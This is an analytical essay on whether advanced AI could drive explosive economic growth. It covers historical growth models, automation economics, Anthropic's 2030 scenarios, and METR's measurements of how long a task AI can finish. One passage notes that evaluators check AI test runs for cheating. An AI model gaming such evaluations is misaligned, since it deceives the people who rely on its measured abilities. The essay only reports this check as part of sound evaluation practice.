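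Errors of this size can create or remove an acceleration. In Roodman's data, output grew 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 4,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but the estimates show only a 49-fold rise, so growth must have sped up. But Roodman weights his data using an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for the year 1. If output that year was 75% higher than the estimate, it only doubled by 1500, and the same growth rate would have produced a hundredfold rise over the previous 10,000 years. The adjusted figures show an 86-fold rise, so nearly all the acceleration before 1500 disappears.

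Roodman checked whether errors in the old data change his result. Scaling the early figures up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7 moved the median only to 2043 or 2050. This offers limited reassurance, because the fit probably depends mostly on the acceleration after 1500, which a one-time industrial transition would also explain.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He pointed out that a model with several modes has more parameters and so ought to fit better, yet it fits the best available data, those since 1500, badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over a few centuries would look much the same. He also reported that in the population figures up to 1700, his estimate of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero.

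In a reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when any value above zero eventually leads to a singularity. That is correct, but a value of 0.1 would put the singularity more than three centuries away, so the objection does little to support a claim about this century. Roodman also conceded that growth may speed up in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past.

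Even if Garfinkel is right about the past, another jump is possible. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Karnofsky, raises the question of whether, if industry was a new mode of growth, another could appear. Steady growth today is also weaker evidence against a jump than against a smooth acceleration. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. It adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth at first, but seven years later it adds about 10. But a theory of occasional jumps gives little idea of when the next one will come.

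### How the link from output to people broke

The demographic transition, in which people have fewer children as they become richer, is a more specific reason to doubt that the old pattern will continue. Kremer's mechanism requires extra output to lead to extra people, which it no longer does. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Von Foerster calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a few weeks ago, if the earlier trend continued. Instead, annual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

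Roodman's equation contains only output, so it can't represent this change. In the equation, an extra trillion dollars of output in 2019 speeds up growth in the same way as extra output did in 1700, when much of the extra output went into feeding more people. When he fitted the same kind of model to population instead, the median date moved to 2175.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) argues that the demographic transition can explain both the long acceleration in growth and its end. Growth sped up while rising output led to more people as well as more machines and better technology. This feedback weakened once population stopped rising in response to output. If new ideas also get harder to find, a research workforce growing at a constant rate produces only a constant rate of progress. This account makes the recent slowdown unsurprising, but it also removes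 the main reason to extend Roodman's curve.

The United States is the clearest case of steady growth. Its output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, and by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived without changing that rate for long. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be so constant. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so steady population growth can't fully explain it. A rising share of people working in research may have made up the difference. Since that share can't rise forever, growth without AI may well slow.

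### Whether AI could restore the link

AI could restore something like the old effect of output on population. A company can spend its revenue on chips and electricity to run more copies of an AI system, much as a richer farming society could feed more children, except that the copies don't need twenty years to grow up. If the copies can do research, more output pays for more researchers, who find more ideas and raise output again. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson points out that the models that best explain steady growth since 1880 also predict acceleration if output can once more increase the population.

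This is a good reply to the claim that the demographic transition ended acceleration for good. But it makes the argument depend on AI, which we can't learn about from the historical data. The copies would have to replace people in research and in most other work, because any tasks left over could limit growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that even slightly diminishing returns to adding machines would eventually bring growth back to an ordinary rate. Better technology might offset those diminishing returns, and we can use models of automated work to examine when it would.

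### How far the record moves the probability

Growth has risen about tenfold before, which undermines the idea that it can't. It averaged about 0.08% a year between 1 and 1500, and about ten times that between 1820 and 1870. But that rise took centuries, and another tenfold rise from today's rate would have to happen by 2100, within 74 years, to count.

Someone who gives Roodman's model a one in ten chance of being right about the future, and otherwise expects ordinary growth, should put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 10%. To put the probability above 50% this way, one must think the model is more likely right than wrong, which is hard to defend after half a century in which growth did not accelerate. Roodman himself argues only that giving the model a little weight makes extreme outcomes more likely. Because the model's possible outcomes include infinite output,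 even a tiny weight makes the average forecast of future output infinite, but a 1% weight adds at most one percentage point to the probability of explosive growth.

The long acceleration favours explosive growth, and the recent steadiness counts against it. A combined likelihood ratio of 2 seems generous, and would raise the probability of the growth version from the 10% prior to 18%. Even that may count some of the evidence twice, because the 10% prior was based on an even chance that AGI arriving by 2100 would cause explosive growth, and past acceleration is one of the usual reasons for thinking the chance is that high.

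Christiano defended the smooth curve, but he concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from his exchange with Garfinkel. He thinks the history mainly weakens the presumption that the future will be like the recent past, which gives him a reason to look at what is happening in the technology.

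## Growth models in which AI does most of the work

In the textbook model of economic growth, an economy can't keep growing quickly just by building more machines. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than twice the output, and each further doubling adds less, because every machine has fewer people to run it. A common version of the model is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, or 1.32. Long-run growth therefore depends on technology and the workforce, and a rich economy can't order more people the way it orders more machines.

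Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. They then count as labour as well as capital, so doubling them doubles output, and the diminishing returns vanish. If technology stays constant, the economy grows at this rate:

growth = share of output invested × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Having AI do most of the work need not by itself cause explosive growth. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year, roughly the US figures. If output rises in proportion to capital, the economy grows 0.7% a year. To grow 30% a year, it would need each dollar of capital to produce $1.75 of output a year, about six times as much as now. The cost of a machine that replaces a worker therefore matters as much as its abilities.

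If the machines also do research, they restore the old feedback from output to ideas, and growth can become hyperbolic. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), Davidson's 2021 report tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving. On that reading, the unconditional chance would be 6% using Davidson's own 20% estimate for AGI by 2100, or 20% using Karnofsky's two-thirds estimate for transformative AI.

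### The case for an explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, were more confident. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". Their estimate includes the chance that the automation never happens. An 80% chance of widespread automation, for example, would imply about a 63% chance of explosive growth once it had happened.

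Their simplest argument leaves out research and depends on what an AI worker would cost. Using an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, they calculated that enough hardware to match it cost about $15,000 a year. In their model, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than about $15,000, so their estimate barely meets that condition. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 and growth stays below 30%. But hardware prices were halving every two and a half years or so, and at that rate the cost would fall tenfold in about eight years. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000. It also assumes that software can use hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

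Adding research makes an explosion easier. Suppose that doubling all the machines multiplies output by 2^β, where β is 1 if there are no diminishing returns. Doubling research input also improves technology, but by less than double, because ideas get harder to find. From a well-known study of American productivity, Erdil and Besiroglu took an exponent of 0.32, so twice the research eventually makes technology about 25% better. The two effects multiply, and growth accelerates if

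β + 0.32 > 1

With β at 1, doubling everything raises output 2.5-fold, enough to more than double everything again. With β at 0.6, output rises only 1.9-fold and growth fades. Growth can therefore still explode with somewhat diminishing returns to machines, as long as β stays above 0.68. That threshold is 1 minus 0.32, but the 0.32 comes from human researchers, and nobody knows whether it would be the same for machines.

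Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who doubts that an explosion is near, accepts this theory. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, an essay from the Washington think tank AEI, quotes him as finding increasing returns when capital replaces all labour in both production and research. The essay objects that a growth model relies on simplifications that were harmless in the economy it was built for but may not be in a very different one. Erdil and Besiroglu are not confident in their estimate for the same reason. But this objection applies to any forecast about an automated economy, including forecasts of slow growth.

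Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments and find none decisive. One is that land, energy or other inputs will run short. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that even a century of growth at 3.5% would make the economy about 30 times larger, which today's kinds of resources couldn't support. At 30% growth, the economy would reach that size in 13 years, so new sources of energy and materials would be needed much sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who make such arguments rarely say how fast growth could become before the limits stopped it.

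They also think regulation is unlikely to prevent an explosion, because countries have strong economic and military reasons to use AI. They expect international restraint to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed proliferation without stopping it. They point out that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery between the 1780s and the 1840s to keep its industrial technology from spreading, but smugglers took both abroad. Governments could, however, slow growth without containing AI. A rule that a person must approve every medical treatment or court judgment would be much easier to enforce than a ban on the technology's spread. How much a few such rules could slow the whole economy depends on how easily other work can make up for the work they restrict.

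### The arithmetic of weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Tasks like this are weak links, and how much they limit total output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited, but if σ is below 1, the scarce tasks cap total output.

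At a σ of 0.5, tasks combine like the stages of a journey. A traveller who could cover half of the route in no time would arrive in half the time, and no improvement on that half could do better. In general, if AI can produce unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, then

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Unlimited output of tasks worth 90% of GDP would multiply GDP by ten. Thorstad's tenfold limit on speeding up an algorithm comes from the same calculation.

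| Share of GDP with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all paid work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

These are one-off gains, so their effect on the growth rate depends on how long they take. A tenfold gain takes about nine years at 30% growth. Spread over thirty years, the same gain adds about 8% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

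The formula also assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to other tasks. If AI takes over 90% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 10%, those tasks get ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. In the middle row of the table, if the displaced half of the workforce joins the other half in its jobs, GDP doubles at a σ of 0.5 instead of rising by 50%, and at 0.3 it rises by nearly half instead of a fifth. Not everyone can retrain, and a software engineer may take years to become an electrician, so the truth probably lies between the two calculations. But the no-movement figures are too low for any change that takes decades.

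Weak links can also explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth explode. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on the rest, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that this effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything, and can prevent an explosion when AI automates research.

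Nobody has measured σ directly. Economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, and most of their estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.9. These should be higher than σ because firms can also move tasks from people to machines. The estimates come from an economy in which people did a large share of all tasks, so they provide little evidence about the last few percent of tasks, which matter most for an explosion.

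### What past automation implies

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to calibrate a model of this kind to American history, setting σ at 0.3. Each task in the model can use people or machines, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity immediately, because the firm switches just when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later, as the machine improves much more than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today is probably not much better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

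They split the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital don't account for, into two parts:

productivity growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

For American private business since 1950, the improvement shared by people and machines was about −0.1% a year, capital's share of income was 0.35, and machines improved by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. Together these give growth of about 1.2% a year, which matches the actual figure. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines did in 1950, 87% of this growth would not have happened, however much the machines improved, because the people doing all the other tasks would have held output back.

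These numbers depend on which tasks machines took over and when. No record of this exists, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. The estimated average for private business rose from 33% of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

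They call this measurement "heroic", and the word is fair. They told ChatGPT not to neglect tasks that machines now do entirely, which could have biased the lists towards automation. They haven't yet repeated the exercise enough times to estimate the error. When they assume the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the main historical finding nearly disappears. Machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the improvement common to all tasks rises to as much as 1.1% a year, which accounts for almost all of the growth they were trying to explain.

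The estimates also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at at least 5 points a year, using a slightly different definition. By March, the minimum across industries was about 3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. That is close to the March results for car making, shops and software, but well below the 87% for private business as a whole.

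In Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with a constant growth rate. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If we extend the rise between 2030 and 2040 with the hyperbolic formula, growth would pass 30% in the early 2050s.

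The growth claim therefore stays false for a long time in the slow version and becomes true within three decades in the fast one. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American trend, so the economy is already growing more slowly than that version assumes. But AI could also exceed the computer industry's record, because human researchers produced that record.

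Whether growth ever explodes depends on the strength of the feedback. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

feedback ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate

If the feedback is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. For private business, the inputs are 0.5% a year for people's improvement, 1.7% for the automation rate and 3% for growth, which gives (0.5 + 2.4) ÷ 3, or slightly less than 1. An automation rate of 1.75% would be enough to reach the threshold. With a σ of 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the feedback would be 1.3. For the computer industry, it is about 2. ChatGPT's estimates can't be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the economy is on.

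The slow pace is a more robust result than the final outcome. In the slow version, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the last tasks: that machines eventually take over all of them, that the human share falls towards zero without reaching it, and that 3% stay with people permanently. Growth eventually explodes under the first assumption and falls to about 0.5% under the last, but the three paths look the same for 75 years.

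### Replies to Jones and Tonetti

Dominic Coey answered an early draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He points out that research in the model improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In reality, companies would earn most by automating the tasks that were holding everyone else back, so they would direct research there. This seems right, and including it would speed up growth in the model. But high prices have long drawn inventors to tasks that are hard to automate, and nursing and building repair still take a lot of human work.

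Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas and so can't represent AI that improves AI. He thinks AI may make new ideas easier to find, which would change parameters that the model bases on past data. Several of the industry data series end in 2017 and none goes beyond 2023, which supports his concern about relying on the past. He also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, next to people and machines. The model already lets capital do any task it can do cheaply enough, so this addition would matter mainly if digital workers could take over many different tasks within a few years, which amounts to a much higher automation rate.

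Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them. The disagreement about robots is probably more important. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient through the night. If a general-purpose robot could do all of these by the mid-2030s, the long history of slow automation would be a poor guide. Without such a robot, physical tasks would still limit output.

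These results come from models rather than observations, so none has a likelihood ratio of its own. They help us estimate how much of the probability of the capability version carries over to the growth version. Someone using Jones and Tonetti's model can put the probability of the growth version above one half only if they think it likely both that the whole economy will automate about as fast as the computer industry did and that no essential task will stay with people permanently. If each has a 70% chance, the product is 49%.

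### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Jones is also an author of a model that Anthropic published in September 2026, with a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by the start of 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Each one multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of cases in which people actually use it, and then applies a productivity gain:

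| Scenario | Work done with AI | Productivity gain on that work | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | +32.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030, does nine-tenths of that work without a human worker, and creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to the public, says this would probably require both self-improving AI and quick adoption. American GDP reaches the $44 trillion that Clark quoted in Bangkok, and nearly all the acceleration comes after 2027.

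Even then, growth is only about half the usual threshold for an explosion. The results would better support the impact version of the claim. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% in less than four years, and nearly 18% of people from office and professional jobs are unemployed. Wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are a third higher.

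Less than half of the extra output comes directly from higher productivity, which rises by about 13%. The rest comes mainly from new capital, such as data centres, and the capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI. The result depends on how easily the economy can add capital, and the model assumes that a 1% rise in the return on capital leads to 3% more of it. That is more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, but Korinek and colleagues justify the assumption by how quickly companies can finance and build computing capacity. If the response is only 1%, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. If capital is available without limit at today's return, the GDP gain is 43%.

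The model can't produce a singularity, whatever its inputs. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario, and new ideas don't make AI better at automating work. Korinek and colleagues instead include the effect of self-improving AI directly in the assumed productivity gains. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop the model in 2030. Anthropic reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

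The scenarios are therefore not evidence against explosive growth in the 2040s, but they show how much has to change for growth to reach even 15% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues put the share of work done with AI in mid-2026 at about 1.4%, since AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it in perhaps a tenth of those cases. The extreme scenario requires that share to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years, while the gain on each task nearly doubles.

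### Five conditions for double-digit growth

AI insiders often predict much more than this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and a researcher at the company advised people to plan for an economy that doubles every year in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas collect such predictions and argue against them in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They are "extremely bullish" about AI's capabilities and agree that nothing in growth theory rules out an explosion, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline.

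They recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich in that time grows at 16.6%. At 30% a year, it would be about fifty times as rich after 15 years. Thinking in levels makes it easier to see how large a claim is, although most people in 1700 would also have thought today's incomes absurd.

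In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, instead of shifting their money to personal services, scarce materials and other goods that still need human work or can't be multiplied.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
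- Technology itself advances explosively because AI automates research.

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 17%. But they overlap. The condition about spending largely restates the one about weak links, and it would matter little if automation covered everything. AI that could automate the whole economy could very probably automate research too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every condition has a probability of 95%, and a 50% chance that every condition has a probability of 45%. Each condition still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance that all five hold rises to 40%.

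Other links work the opposite way. As automation becomes more complete, fewer people earn wages to buy the output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay in the same newsletter, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that an economy built on mass markets must decline if machines take most of the jobs. Owners of capital or governments could spend instead, but that would require large changes in taxes, investment or both. More capable AI also makes attackers more capable, and Jones warns that an economy with weak links is easy to damage because breaking one can be enough. The true figure could therefore be well below 40%.

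The five conditions are also probably not all necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with cheap AI workers reaches 30% growth without any improvement in technology. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% with hardly any extra growth in general ideas, though it needs AI itself to improve very fast. Automated research may be necessary for growth that keeps accelerating for decades, but cheap AI labour and heavy investment could produce a few years of double-digit growth.

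Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so one can accept their view of the next 15 years and still agree with Erdil and Besiroglu about the century. Moll's bet with MacAskill runs only to the end of 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the 15% rise is measured from the highest level reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession isn't enough. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Anthropic's extreme scenario would narrowly win the bet for MacAskill in 2030, because its continuously compounded growth rate of 15.4% equals about 16.6% over a year, or roughly 16% per person.

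## Trends in computing power and in the tasks AI can finish

Data on past automation can't show whether AI will follow Jones and Tonetti's fast path or their slow one, but measurements of AI itself may help. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It reports the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, measured by the time a person needs to do them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

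METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates. An AI system with suitable tools then attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

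The last step is to fit a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, and h and k are the numbers that fit the AI system's results best. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of k shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes. METR reports the first two but not the third, which would require a large number of very short tasks.

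A horizon of 8 hours refers to tasks that take people 8 hours. AI usually works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

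### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the 50% horizon on two versions of the task suite:

| Models released | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for models before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

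METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main figures. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This task length, called the horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so the horizon of the best models has grown almost 700-fold in under four years.

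Progress clearly sped up around 2024, but there is little sign that it has kept speeding up since. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the range of METR's estimates for the period since 2024. The recent values are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes a 40-hour work week, so we can't rule out that AI had already reached that level in February.

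The interval is so wide because the suite had too few long tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them. METR therefore warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help, although according to its full title the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the recorded human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks would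 be too short, and the true growth would be faster than estimated.

Doublings may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look too fast while models were in the easier range, but it can't explain the later speed-up, which came in the harder range. On METR's new task suite, the time horizon doubled about every 5.7 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), which reached one hour. It then doubled about every 3.7 months until Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which reached 5 hours 20 minutes.

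### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people whose times serve as the baseline are also new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

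Part of the reason is that companies train the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best when a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update also tested work that requires judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful experiments is a large part of AI research, so the first result matters a good deal for the capability version of the claim.

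Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the six included the two most capable models on its index of AI capabilities. An employee has to do nearly everything acceptably, so this is a much harder test than finishing half of a set of tasks.

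Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing the task lengths that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons expected from the same models' general test scores. At 80% success, the expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon grew equally fast, the 33-fold gap would only be a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, so the delay may be getting longer. Four months is a short period, and the METR horizons in his comparison are estimates. Still, this is the most serious evidence against reading METR's trend as a measure of how fast AI is taking over work.

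### When AI could finish a month-long task

Going from a work week to a month of work (about 167 hours) takes about 2.1 doublings, and reaching a year (about 2,000 hours) takes 5.6. The table extends the trend from November 2026 at both the current doubling time and the 2019 to 2025 average. The last row assumes that the horizon for real work is now 33 times shorter, based on Naam's ratio for OpenAI.

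| 50% success at | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| A month-long test task | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| A year-long test task | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| A month of real company work | January 2029 | September 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date for the month-long test task by less than six months. Switching from test tasks to real work moves it by at least a year and a half, and by more if Naam is right that the horizon for real work is growing more slowly. If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, every date in the first column moves by about four months.

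None of these dates applies to the capability version, because nobody knows what horizon it requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to forecast when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They once relied on METR's horizon alone, but they consider it unclear which value marks that point, or whether any finite value does. They now also use two other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers.

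If an AI system were at least as good as people at software tasks of every length, its horizon would be infinite, because there would be no length at which its success rate fell below one half. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI is going to match people at tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Some forecasters expect this because the skills needed for a two-year project may hardly differ from those needed for a one-year project. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. The doubling time has since shortened, but one speed-up is not enough to tell a hyperbolic curve from a faster exponential. Lifland and colleagues say that disagreement about the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different predictions.

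### Computing power, algorithms and effective compute

An obvious cause of the steady improvement is that companies have been training AI with rapidly growing amounts of computing power. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also contribute, because they achieve the same result with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

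*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, effective compute grows almost 13-fold a year. The time horizon grew 3.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, roughly the square root of the growth in effective compute. On these figures, a model with a hundred times the effective compute could do tasks about ten times as long.

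At tenfold growth a year, the horizon is now rising nearly as fast as effective compute was rising in those estimates. Either the inputs are growing faster than they did, or each increase in effective compute now lengthens the horizon by more. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, also shows a speed-up. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The index is useful confirmation because it covers more subjects than METR's tasks, but it isn't independent evidence because many of the same models are behind both trends. The scale has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points a year doesn't mean that AI is improving twice as fast in any practical sense.

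The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Part of the speed-up may be temporary. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without new chips by raising the share to 50%. After that, moving chips from other training can at most double the amount, and further growth requires more computing power. Gains might then slow, unless companies find another method that starts with a small share of training compute.

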